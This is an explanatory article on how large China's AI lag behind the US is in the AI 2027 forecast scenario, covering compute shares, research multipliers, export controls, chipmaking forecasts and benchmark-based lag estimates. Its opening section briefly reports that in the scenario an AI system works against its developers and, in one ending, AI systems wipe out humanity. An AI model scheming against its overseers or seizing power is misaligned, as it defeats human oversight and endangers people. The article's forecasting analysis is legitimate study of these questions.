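# The Size of China's AI Lag in the AI 2027 Scenario

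## What AI 2027 says about China's position

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast of artificial intelligence written as a story, with short dated chapters running from mid-2025 to 2030. It was published on 3 April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI systems to build the next one faster, and by the end of 2027 its systems are far more able than any person. Its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. *AI 2027* describes DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others in China as all having strong AI projects, and uses an invented name to avoid singling one out. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean wrote the supplements on computing power and security. Scott Alexander,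 a blogger, rewrote the text in a livelier style.

AI 2027 went through many drafts, each written one period at a time by asking what would happen next. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a single track until October 2027. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI system is working against them. In October, after a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press, a committee has to decide whether to keep using the system. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and its AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read, and a small group of humans stays in charge. AI 2027 recommends neither ending, though its authors think slowing down is the better choice. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their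 single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Compute, frontier, lag and multiplier

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, test and run AI models. *AI 2027* measures the compute for a single training run in FLOP, the number of additions and multiplications performed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and OpenBrain's Agent-0 takes 10^27, fifty times as many. *AI 2027* measures the total compute of a company or country by counting chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts every AI chip into its equivalent in H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, and leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient. China has about 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 of the scenario.

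The frontier means the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, including any that only their developer can use. At the end of 2025 in the scenario, customers can buy Agent-0, but the frontier is Agent-1, which only OpenBrain has.

A lag is the time between one side reaching a level of AI capability and the other side reaching it. If OpenBrain first has a model that can do a certain programming job in January and DeepCent first has one in July, DeepCent's lag is six months. The same lag can correspond to a large or small difference between the two companies' scores on the same test in July.

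The research progress multiplier is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, which means it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier excludes the growth of compute, which AI 2027 credits with about half of current progress. By its estimate, a multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about five times. Because the multiplier compares a company with itself, two companies with the same multiplier can progress at different speeds if one would be slower without AI, for instance because it has fewer chips for experiments.

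### The dated lags

The AI 2027 scenario states at several points how far DeepCent is behind OpenBrain, usually with a figure for compute or research speed.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain | What else the authors give |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute |
| February 2027 | No figure | China steals a copy of Agent-2; OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute |
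| August 2027 | Two months | Multiplier of 10 against 25; DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace; China has 10% of world compute, OpenBrain alone 20% |
| September and October 2027 | Still two months | OpenBrain has Agent-4 and a multiplier of about 50 |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months | OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None; the two have AIs of similar capability | OpenBrain has gone back to a less capable but more transparent model |
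| February 2028, slowdown ending | "Close behind", with no figure in months | Multiplier of 150 against 200 |

In AI 2027, China's lag shrinks before it grows, and it is never more than six months. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts it at about six months until early 2027, after which theft shortens it. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence copies the weights of Agent-2, the numbers the model learned in training, which anyone with enough chips can run. Six months later DeepCent is two months behind. The lag then grows only in the race ending, where it reaches three months in November. The chapter on mid-2026 does say that China is falling behind on algorithms because its weaker models give its researchers less help, and this worry pushes Beijing towards the theft.

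AI 2027 gives no figure for the lag at the moment of the theft. DeepCent then has a copy of OpenBrain's best model, so in one sense its lag is close to zero. But OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day and has its successor, Agent-3, in March, while DeepCent spends about a month getting the stolen model to run well on a mix of chips. A spy inside OpenBrain keeps passing secrets to Beijing, including the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, until American wiretaps expose the spy in August. From then on DeepCent has to train its own models, with fewer chips, just as Washington tightens its export controls. AI 2027 describes the gap at this point as "more likely to lengthen than shorten".

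The August figures fit together better than they first appear to. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June 2027, so DeepCent, with a multiplier of 10 in August, is where OpenBrain was two months before. The lag then grows if DeepCent takes longer than OpenBrain did to make the same progress. OpenBrain needed two months to get from 10 to 25. If DeepCent needed three because of its shortage of chips, it would reach 25 in November, three months after OpenBrain, which matches the lag that the race ending gives for that month. AI 2027 does not set out this calculation, and its phrase "half the pace" is less precise than its other numbers. The multipliers alone put DeepCent at two-fifths of OpenBrain's speed, before any allowance for its smaller stock of compute.

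A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean that DeepCent is closer in ability. In the first half of 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5, so a six-month lag corresponds to about nine months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary human rate. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lag corresponds to 20 to 50 months of such progress. By this calculation, the lag falls by two-thirds while the distance in algorithms at least doubles. This explains why American officials in the story can worry that a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent defenceless in cyberwarfare, and why nobody in Beijing is much reassured by being only two months behind.

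AI 2027 treats its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because for those years it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it has AI systems speeding up AI research, and it says the resulting progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. The six-month lag falls in the earlier period. The two-month and three-month lags depend on a successful theft in a particular month and on multipliers that nobody has yet observed. By October 2026, only the date in the table's first row had passed.

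### Where the six months comes from

The main support for the six-month figure is a footnote about two real models. DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in text before answering, in January 2025, one month after OpenAI released o1. AI 2027 describes R1 as competitive with o1 but argues that the true lag was longer than a month. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, and so presumably had an earlier version with roughly R1's ability a few months before o1's release. DeepSeek's lag would then be those few months plus the month between the releases.

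This adjustment raises the lag from one month to perhaps four or five. AI 2027 does not explain how it reaches six, or why a lag inferred for January 2025 should hold for mid-2026. The six-month figure is best read as an informed judgement, and the footnote gives a reason to put the lag above one month. The adjustment also counts only OpenAI's delay. DeepSeek must also have finished R1 some time before releasing it, and a comparison of what each company had internally would need both delays. If DeepSeek held R1 back for several weeks, the lag shrinks by the same amount. The argument needs only that OpenAI's delay was longer than DeepSeek's, which is plausible for a company that was ahead and had less reason to hurry, but the footnote contains no evidence about DeepSeek's delay.

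The footnote does make clear that AI 2027 measures DeepCent's lag against OpenBrain's best models, including those it keeps to itself. Dean is explicit that his six months refers to the "internal frontier capabilities" of the United States. The distinction matters in 2027 because OpenBrain never sells the full Agent-2. After Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it, its next public release is Agent-3-mini, in July 2027. From February until July, DeepCent therefore has a model more capable than anything an American customer can buy. An analyst in the story who judged by public products that spring could reasonably conclude that the United States had no lead, even though OpenBrain was fully automating its programming work in those months. The short summary on the AI 2027 website makes the general point that the public is already months behind what companies have internally, and that those months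 come to represent a much larger difference in capability once AI does the research.

### DeepCent and OpenBrain's American rivals

In the chapter on late 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues introduce OpenBrain and say they imagine "the others" to be three to nine months behind it. They do not say who the others are. The remark comes just before the first mention of DeepCent and most naturally refers to the other large American AI companies, though it could include Chinese ones as well. On either reading, a six-month lag puts DeepCent in the middle of the field, behind OpenBrain's closest American rival and ahead of its most distant one.

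During 2027 DeepCent moves ahead of the trailing American companies. In July those companies release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind OpenBrain, perhaps a little more. A month later DeepCent is two months behind. The comparison is rough because the American figure is based on released products, and these companies may well have better systems in-house, but that is unlikely to account for a four-month difference. The obvious cause is that DeepCent has stolen Agent-2 and the trailing American companies have not.

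In AI 2027, the American lead over China is OpenBrain's alone. Without OpenBrain, American developers would be level with DeepCent in 2026 and behind it by the summer of 2027. The scenario does not depend on Chinese developers being weak. AI 2027 places the best of them level with a typical American competitor of OpenBrain, despite having far fewer chips.

### The authors' later summary

Some readers objected that the scenario underrated China. *Why America Wins*, a reply on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, puts the Chinese lag at three to six months through 2028 and says China is never able to close the gap fully. It attributes the lag to compute.

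Describing China's lag as three to six months does not quite match the story in AI 2027. That range covers the lag in mid-2026 and in November 2027 of the race ending, but it leaves out August to October 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind and OpenBrain's leaders cite that figure as a reason not to pause. It also does not fit the slowdown ending, in which DeepCent closes the gap in December 2027 because OpenBrain has spent the autumn rebuilding its systems while DeepCent pressed on. OpenBrain pulls ahead again over the following two months, after the President uses emergency powers to give it most of the compute of its American competitors.

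The story gives no lag in months for 2028 that could be compared with the summary. Its last such figure is three months, in November 2027. The slowdown ending gives multipliers of 150 and 200 for February 2028 but does not convert them into time. The race ending only describes the models. DeepCent's is mildly superhuman early in the year, and OpenBrain's is far beyond human experts in every field by the middle of it. The summary's claim about 2028 is thus a view held outside the narrative.

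## The argument from computing power

The AI Futures Project bases its case for a lasting American lead on how many chips each country has. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15%, and all other countries together 10%. In *Why America Wins*, it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if China keeps smuggling in chips as successfully as it does now and its own factories produce more.

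The project bases its forecast of stable shares on chip costs and budgets. Export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the most cost-effective chips, and the project tentatively estimates that they pay 60% more for each unit of compute. Public reports also put their 2025 spending on AI chips at about a quarter of what American companies spent. On these figures, American companies add 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6). That is more than the existing ratio of five to one, so China's share should slowly fall. The project concludes only that the gap will stay about the same size, which is more cautious because reports of spending may well miss smuggled chips.

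The project argues that the lag can be as short as three to six months despite the five-to-one ratio in compute, because no company has all of its country's chips. It estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has about 15% of the world total and uses some of that for purposes other than AI. It puts OpenAI's share at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. The lag depends on how much compute a single AI project can use, so a country with fewer chips can partly catch up by concentrating more of them in one place.

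In the scenario, China pools its chips from 2026 until one national project has 10% of the world's AI compute, out of the country's 15%. American compute stays spread across companies, though the leading company's share rises from the current 10–15% to 15–20%, because AI 2027 considers concentration more likely than dispersal. The American leader then has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which AI 2027 calls a modest lead.

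The *AI 2027* scenario gives slightly different numbers. In mid-2026 a collective led by DeepCent has almost half of China's AI compute, or about 6% of the world total. By August 2027 DeepCent has nearly all of China's compute, but China's share of the world total has fallen to 10%. DeepCent therefore reaches about 10% of the world total by pooling almost everything China has, whereas in *Why America Wins* it does so by pooling two-thirds of a larger stock.

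### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

*Why America Wins* does not show how a ratio of 1.5 to 2 becomes a lag of three to six months. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, offered a conversion later in 2025. His Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years.

He gives no derivation, but there is a simple one. Suppose the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor g each year, and the leader always has R times as much as the follower. The follower then reaches the leader's present compute after log R ÷ log g years. If compute grows tenfold every one to two years, a twofold deficit takes 3.6 to 7.2 months to make up, and a 1.5-fold deficit takes two to four. The scenario's ratio therefore gives a lag of two to seven months, close to the project's three to six.

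Under the formula, the lag stays fixed as long as the ratio and the growth rate do, but it gets longer if growth slows and the ratio stays the same. For example, if compute only doubled each year, a twofold deficit would take a full year to make up.

The formula leaves out algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes the other half of progress. Alexander writes that most algorithmic advances in one country quickly reach the other or are stolen by it. A follower with access to the leader's algorithms benefits from both those and its own new chips, so it should reach the leader's old level of capability in about half the time. The scenario's ratio would then give a lag of one to four months.

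The project's own estimates allow a rough test on real companies. OpenAI, with 5–10% of world compute, had five to ten times as much as DeepSeek. Alexander's conversion gives DeepSeek a lag of 8 to 24 months, or 4 to 12 after halving for shared algorithms. The AI 2027 footnote on R1 implies that DeepSeek was perhaps four or five months behind in January 2025, at the bottom of the halved range. Google had 1.5 to 3 times as much compute as OpenAI, which gives OpenAI a lag of 2 to 11 months, or 1 to 6 after halving. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the top American companies zero to two months apart.

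Part of the mismatch comes from the figures, since a company's share of world compute is a poor guide to how much compute it uses for its best model. But the direction is the same in both cases, and Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes a similar mismatch between the two countries. Anthropic, which argues against making it easier for China to catch up, says democracies have a "substantial lead in compute" while Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence.

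If DeepSeek was four or five months behind with a tenth to a fifth of OpenAI's chips, a pooled Chinese project with half of OpenBrain's chips ought to be closer than that. A lag of three to six months therefore looks a little long if China has pooled its compute, though about right if it has not. The number of chips still matters, but it explains less of the lag than *Why America Wins* suggests.

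### Pooling and export controls

The project lists rapid Chinese pooling among its conservative assumptions, those that favour China, but there are reasons to doubt that it will happen. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in written testimony that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". In his account they want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, which gives them little reason to move most of the country's chips into one laboratory. Alexander, relying mostly on personal conversations, describes a similar strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China would accept a lag in models for about ten years, catch up in chips, and lead in applications. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money prediction market, traders gave a 9%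 chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research by then.

If Chinese companies did not pool their compute, the largest Chinese project would have far less than 10% of the world total. If China's biggest company had a fifth of the country's compute, as Google does in America, it would have 3% of the world total, and the American leader would have five to seven times as much.

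The national shares are also less certain than they look. The 75% and 15% are estimates for 2024, and later accounts tend to repeat them. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* gives the same split and adds that the gap is widening, but because its numbers are identical, it is hardly independent confirmation. Alexander's essay puts the American lead in total compute at ten to one, twice the ratio in *Why America Wins*. If America still has three-quarters of the world's compute, a tenfold lead leaves China with 7 or 8%, so China could not put 10% of the total into one project even if it pooled everything.

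For 2026, the essay relies on projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China directly.

The table shows how each case changes the lag. It starts from the 2024 shares and assumes, for illustration, that America doubles its stock of chips in one year while China adds the fraction given by the projection. Except in the row without pooling, the Chinese project has two-thirds of China's chips and the American leader keeps its 15–20 points out of every 75.

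| Case | American leader's compute relative to the largest Chinese project's | Lag on Alexander's conversion | Lag if shared algorithms supply half of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own premises | 1.5 to 2 times | 2–7 months | 1–4 months |
| China does not pool | 5 to 7 times | 8–20 months | 4–10 months |
| One year without smuggling | 2.6 to 3.4 times | 5–13 months | 2–6 months |
| One year with smuggling at the usual rate | 2 to 2.7 times | 4–10 months | 2–5 months |
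| One year with direct sales of advanced chips | 0.9 to 1.1 times | About none | About none |

Direct sales make the largest difference. One year of them would bring a pooled Chinese project level with the American leader. Smuggling matters less over one year, though its effect would build up. The results in the table also depend heavily on whether China pools its computing power, a political choice that export controls do not affect.

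The AI Futures Project gives export controls more weight than anything else. It thinks enforcement could be the difference between a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 and a strong lead that lasts until 2035 and beyond. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has a budget of $200 million, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has recommended $57 million more for enforcement. The project's statement that China never fully closes the gap covers the years through 2028. If enforcement stays as weak as it was in 2025, the project expects the gap to close soon afterwards.

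### If the takeoff comes in the 2030s

*Why America Wins* concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to speed up its own development until the 2030s. It gives two reasons. China has a large advantage in electricity, which matters little while chips are the scarcer input. China may also be making significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if America enforces its controls robustly and extends them to key equipment and components.

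In 2025 the project judged Chinese chipmaking to be well behind. Huawei could design chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but it relied on wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's best chips. SMIC, the Chinese company trying to replace TSMC's wafers, had lower yields and worse performance. To match Nvidia's frontier server, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 server needed about twice the wafer and memory area, even with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory.

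The AI Futures Project returned to the question in June 2026 with *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Photolithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. An older kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), can produce chips down to the 7-nanometre generation if the factory repeats the printing step several times.

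The forecast compares China's progress with ASML's history. One method adds the time the world industry needed to get from early development to large-scale production to the date when China began. The other finds the ASML machine that most resembles China's best prototype and adds the years ASML needed from that point. For DUV machines capable of 7-nanometre production, the first method gives 2032 to 2038 and the second 2033 to 2036. For EUV machines, they give 2038 to 2044 and 2037 to 2039, respectively.

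These base rates come from a single company, and the forecast lists reasons to depart from them in both directions. China may move faster because it knows which technical approach worked, employs former ASML engineers and has a state fund seeking to invest $48 billion, but its component suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were and its chipmakers have shown little interest in inferior domestic machines. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, is more optimistic about China's progress and predicted in March 2026 that it would have fully domestic DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is sceptical. It attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions, and finds that domestic efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the gap.

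The 2026 forecast weakens the concession about the 2030s but does not remove it, because China can make its own chips on foreign machines. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and the Dutch government still allows sales of one immersion model, although a bill in the US Congress would stop them. TrendForce (2026), a market research company, reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. If a takeoff happened in 2032, China would probably have many more chips than it has today, most of them several generations behind TSMC's. Whether quantity would make up for quality is a separate question, but China's electricity advantage would help, because older chips use more power for the same work.

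### Why the lag grows once AIs do the research

With a fixed compute ratio and steady growth, the follower stays the same number of months behind. In AI 2027 the lag instead grows from two months in August 2027 to three months that November in the race ending. By then AIs are doing most of the research, and OpenBrain has more chips to run both the AIs and their experiments.

In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write and test code, and 25% for experiments, which are the bottleneck. In March, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, partly because there aren't enough chips to test its ideas. *Why America Wins* cites an extreme case from the project's takeoff model, in which AIs as good as the best human researchers enlarge the research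 staff a thousandfold and progress speeds up only 25 times. The project uses this result mainly to argue that a larger pool of Chinese talent could not make up for a shortage of chips.

The same figures suggest how much a chip shortage slows research. If a thousand times the labour gives 25 times the speed, and the relationship is smooth, each doubling of labour adds about 38% to the speed. If doubling labour and experiments together doubles the speed, then doubling the compute for experiments alone adds about 45%. But AI workers also run on chips, so a company with half the chips has half the AI workers and half the experiments, and moves at half the speed. This matches DeepCent in August 2027, which has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace.

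The argument depends heavily on the assumption that research speed rises in proportion to chips, and the evidence for that is thin. The project points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. But that figure covers more than research experiments, and a company can spend heavily on compute without getting proportional returns.

If DeepCent needs k times as long as OpenBrain to get from one level of capability to the next, its lag grows by (k − 1) times the months OpenBrain took. OpenBrain takes six months to get from its June 2027 level to superintelligence in December, and DeepCent reaches the June level two months after OpenBrain. DeepCent therefore reaches superintelligence eight months after OpenBrain if k is 2, as "half the pace" suggests, or five months after if k is 1.5. Only the five-month lag fits the project's summary of three to six months through 2028.

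The formula also distinguishes a widening gap in algorithms from a growing lag in months, which the scenario conflates. If k is 1, meaning that DeepCent has as many chips as OpenBrain, the lag stays at two months however high the multiplier climbs. A rising multiplier widens the gap in algorithms, but the lag grows only if DeepCent has fewer chips, and it then keeps growing for as long as the takeoff lasts.

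A slower takeoff would therefore produce a longer lag, other things being equal. In the February 2026 grading, Lifland gave his median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence as about two years, and Kokotajlo's as about one. At half OpenBrain's speed, DeepCent would fall a further one to two years behind over that period. But a slower takeoff would also give China more time to steal a model, build chips or buy them.

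AI 2027 also includes the opposing argument, that diminishing returns let the follower catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that a high multiplier cannot last, because research runs into limits. In their example, ordinary research would reach a plateau after five to ten years, and AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same plateau in 18 to 37 days. In September 2027 OpenBrain is close to the limits of the design behind Agent-4. If it got stuck there, DeepCent would reach the same limits weeks or months later, and OpenBrain would lose its lead in algorithms and keep only its advantage in chips. The scenario avoids this by giving OpenBrain a new design, Agent-5, so the widening lag depends on new designs not running out before the race ends.

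Leaks would also tend to keep the lag from growing. The project argues against a Chinese advantage in talent partly on the grounds that companies everywhere steal or copy each other's algorithms, and it doubts that this will stop entirely by 2027–28. A follower that learns the leader's methods does not have to repeat the research, so its k falls towards 1. In the story, the lag starts to grow after American wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy in OpenBrain. If some secrets kept leaking, as *Why America Wins* predicts, the lag would grow more slowly or might not grow at all.

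America's compute advantage is also vulnerable, because TSMC makes more than 80% of its AI chips in August 2027 of the story and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an alternative scenario, describes the destruction of TSMC, which puts a hard limit on compute for about five years. OpenBrain still has the world's largest cluster, but it cannot train a model more than about ten times larger than its current ones, while China pools its resources to overtake. Both companies keep releasing new flagship models.

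### What the project has said since publication

The AI Futures Project has written more about timelines since 2025 than about China's lag. Its February 2026 grading covers the scenario's predictions for 2025, so it doesn't assess DeepCent's lag, for which the scenario first gives a dated figure in mid-2026. The project did grade the claim that OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, and concluded that the race "appears to be closer than we predicted", with leads of zero to two months among the top American companies. The scenario gives the American lead to OpenBrain alone, but several American companies were near the front at the end of 2025, and China would have had to overtake all of them to lead.

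The results were mixed for the quantities that drive the compute argument. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of how large that speedup was in early 2025. The project also expected growth in training compute to slow. By the formula above, slower growth lengthens the lag that a given compute ratio produces, but a later takeoff gives China more time to reduce the ratio.

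Overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. The project calculated that at this rate the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. The second range reaches the decade in which *Why America Wins* concedes that China would be strong. Lifland's own estimate was later. His median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, and a two-year takeoff after that would put superintelligence well inside the same decade.

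The project's forecasts then moved in America's favour. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly again. The AI Futures Project (2026) titled its 10 November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

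In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland described a tradeoff between detail and likelihood. The team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and a specific hypothesis can be worth stating even if it is unlikely. The two-month and three-month lags are details of this kind. The project depends more on the general claim that America keeps a compute lead until the takeoff, and its 2026 work on lithography and timelines has on the whole made that claim easier to defend.

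## How test scores are turned into a lag in months

AI 2027 gives China's lag in months, but AI tests produce scores. When an American and a Chinese model take the same test, the difference between their results is a score gap, measured in points or percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) refers to this gap when it says the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Measuring a lag in months also requires dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

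A score gap alone is weak evidence of how many months one model trails another. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by six percentage points on graduate-level science questions and by 34 on a programming test, though the two models came out a day apart. Both got at least 90% on the science questions, which left little room for a difference.

Analysts get from scores to months in two ways. Date matching compares the dates on which each side reached the same score S:

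*Lag = date a Chinese model first reached S − date an American model first reached S*

Rate conversion takes today's score gap and works out how long the frontier needs to cover that distance:

*Lag in months = 12 × score gap ÷ the frontier's progress in points per year*

Date matching needs a history of scored models, while rate conversion needs only two current scores and a rate. If the frontier rose smoothly and scores had no error, both methods would give the same lag.

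### One scale for different tests

Both methods need scores that are comparable across years, and most models from different years have not taken the same tests. Old tests become too easy to separate new models, and new tests are too hard for old ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI uses its simplest form:

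*Probability that a model solves a task = σ(model's capability − task's difficulty)*

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

For example, suppose an older model gets 50% on an old test and a newer model gets 75%. The older model's odds of success are 1 to 1 and the newer model's are 3 to 1, which is three times as high. Then suppose that only the newer model takes a harder test, and gets 50%. The older model's odds on that test should be a third of the newer model's, or 1 to 3, which means a score of about 25%. This puts both models and both tests on one scale, and any other model that takes either test can be placed on it too. CAISI counts a threefold increase in the odds as 200 points. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so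 Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks (standard AI tests) in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their formula gives a model's expected score on a whole benchmark, and adds a slope for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

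*Expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))*

A model with a single capability number can therefore score very differently on different tests. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

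CAISI fits its model to single tasks, whereas Ho and colleagues use average scores because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Using averages lets them cover more tests, but splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subject areas, so its results depend on which areas it picked.

Both scales also reduce a model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. China's lag could likewise be short in mathematics and long in programming, and the lag measured by a single index would fall somewhere in between.

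### Four months or seven

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The comparison is relevant to China because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. From 1 January to 28 May, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed model (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months.

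A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The May analysis also likened the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. For each day in the period, it finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To judge significance, it recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of those resamples, even if the frontier model is ahead in the rest. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag rose from four months to six.

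For example, on 28 May, the last day of the period, the best open-weight model with a score was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.6. The first closed model above that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so the lag on central scores was a little over six months. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and December's GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the resamples, but did not do so against GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, the lag would instead be counted from 5 February and be under four months.

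The one-month difference between the six- and seven-month figures is small enough to come from rounding and the uneven pace of releases. The frontier barely moved between GPT-5 in August and Gemini 3 Pro in November, then rose by about three points in a day. The eight-and-a-half-month figure is longer because it measures the time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 Pro had come within half a point of GPT-5.5 seven weeks earlier, about seven months after GPT-5.

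Four months is best read as the shortest lag that the scores do not rule out, and six or seven as the central estimate. The 5% rule also means that poor data can shorten the lag, because a model with few test results has an uncertain score, which makes it harder to show that an older rival is better. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, had a similar mismatch, with a reported lag of three months but a gap of about 7 points, which is six months at 14 points a year.

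### Choices that move the answer

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is an example of how much the remaining choices affect the lag. Epoch AI gives it 157.3 points, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The table shows its lag on release day, calculated from the same set of scores.

| Method | Point of comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Date matching, all American models | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 |
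| Date matching, without OpenAI's Pro versions | GPT-5.5, 23 April | 2.8 |
| Date matching, Anthropic's models only | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 1.6 |
| Rate conversion from the 5.2-point gap | Claude Fable 5, the highest score at the time | 4.4 |
| Date on which the frontier's trend line passed 157.3 | About 10 February | 5.1 |
| Date matching, low end of Kimi K3's interval | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 7.1 |
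| Date matching, high end of Kimi K3's interval | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 2.8 |

The lag depends heavily on which frontier model is used for comparison. The newsletter writer scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that GPT-5.6 Sol came out 7 days before Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 37 days before, and Opus 4.8 49 days before. On the index, Sol and Fable 5 score clearly above Kimi K3, and Opus 4.8 scores about the same. Counting from Opus 4.8 gives a lag of 49 days, but that is Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic. OpenAI had reached the same level in March, and a national lag has to start from the date the first American company got there.

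The error bars make nearly as much difference. The rows for the two ends of Kimi K3's interval are rough because they treat the American scores as exact, but they show that a point or two of error can move the lag by months. An analyst can also decide in advance how close two scores must be to count as equal. Epoch AI's US–China comparison, which found an average lag of seven months, treats scores within one point as the same. On Epoch's September 2026 scores, China matched OpenAI's o3 in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking under that rule, but not until late January 2026 with Kimi K2.5 under a strict comparison.

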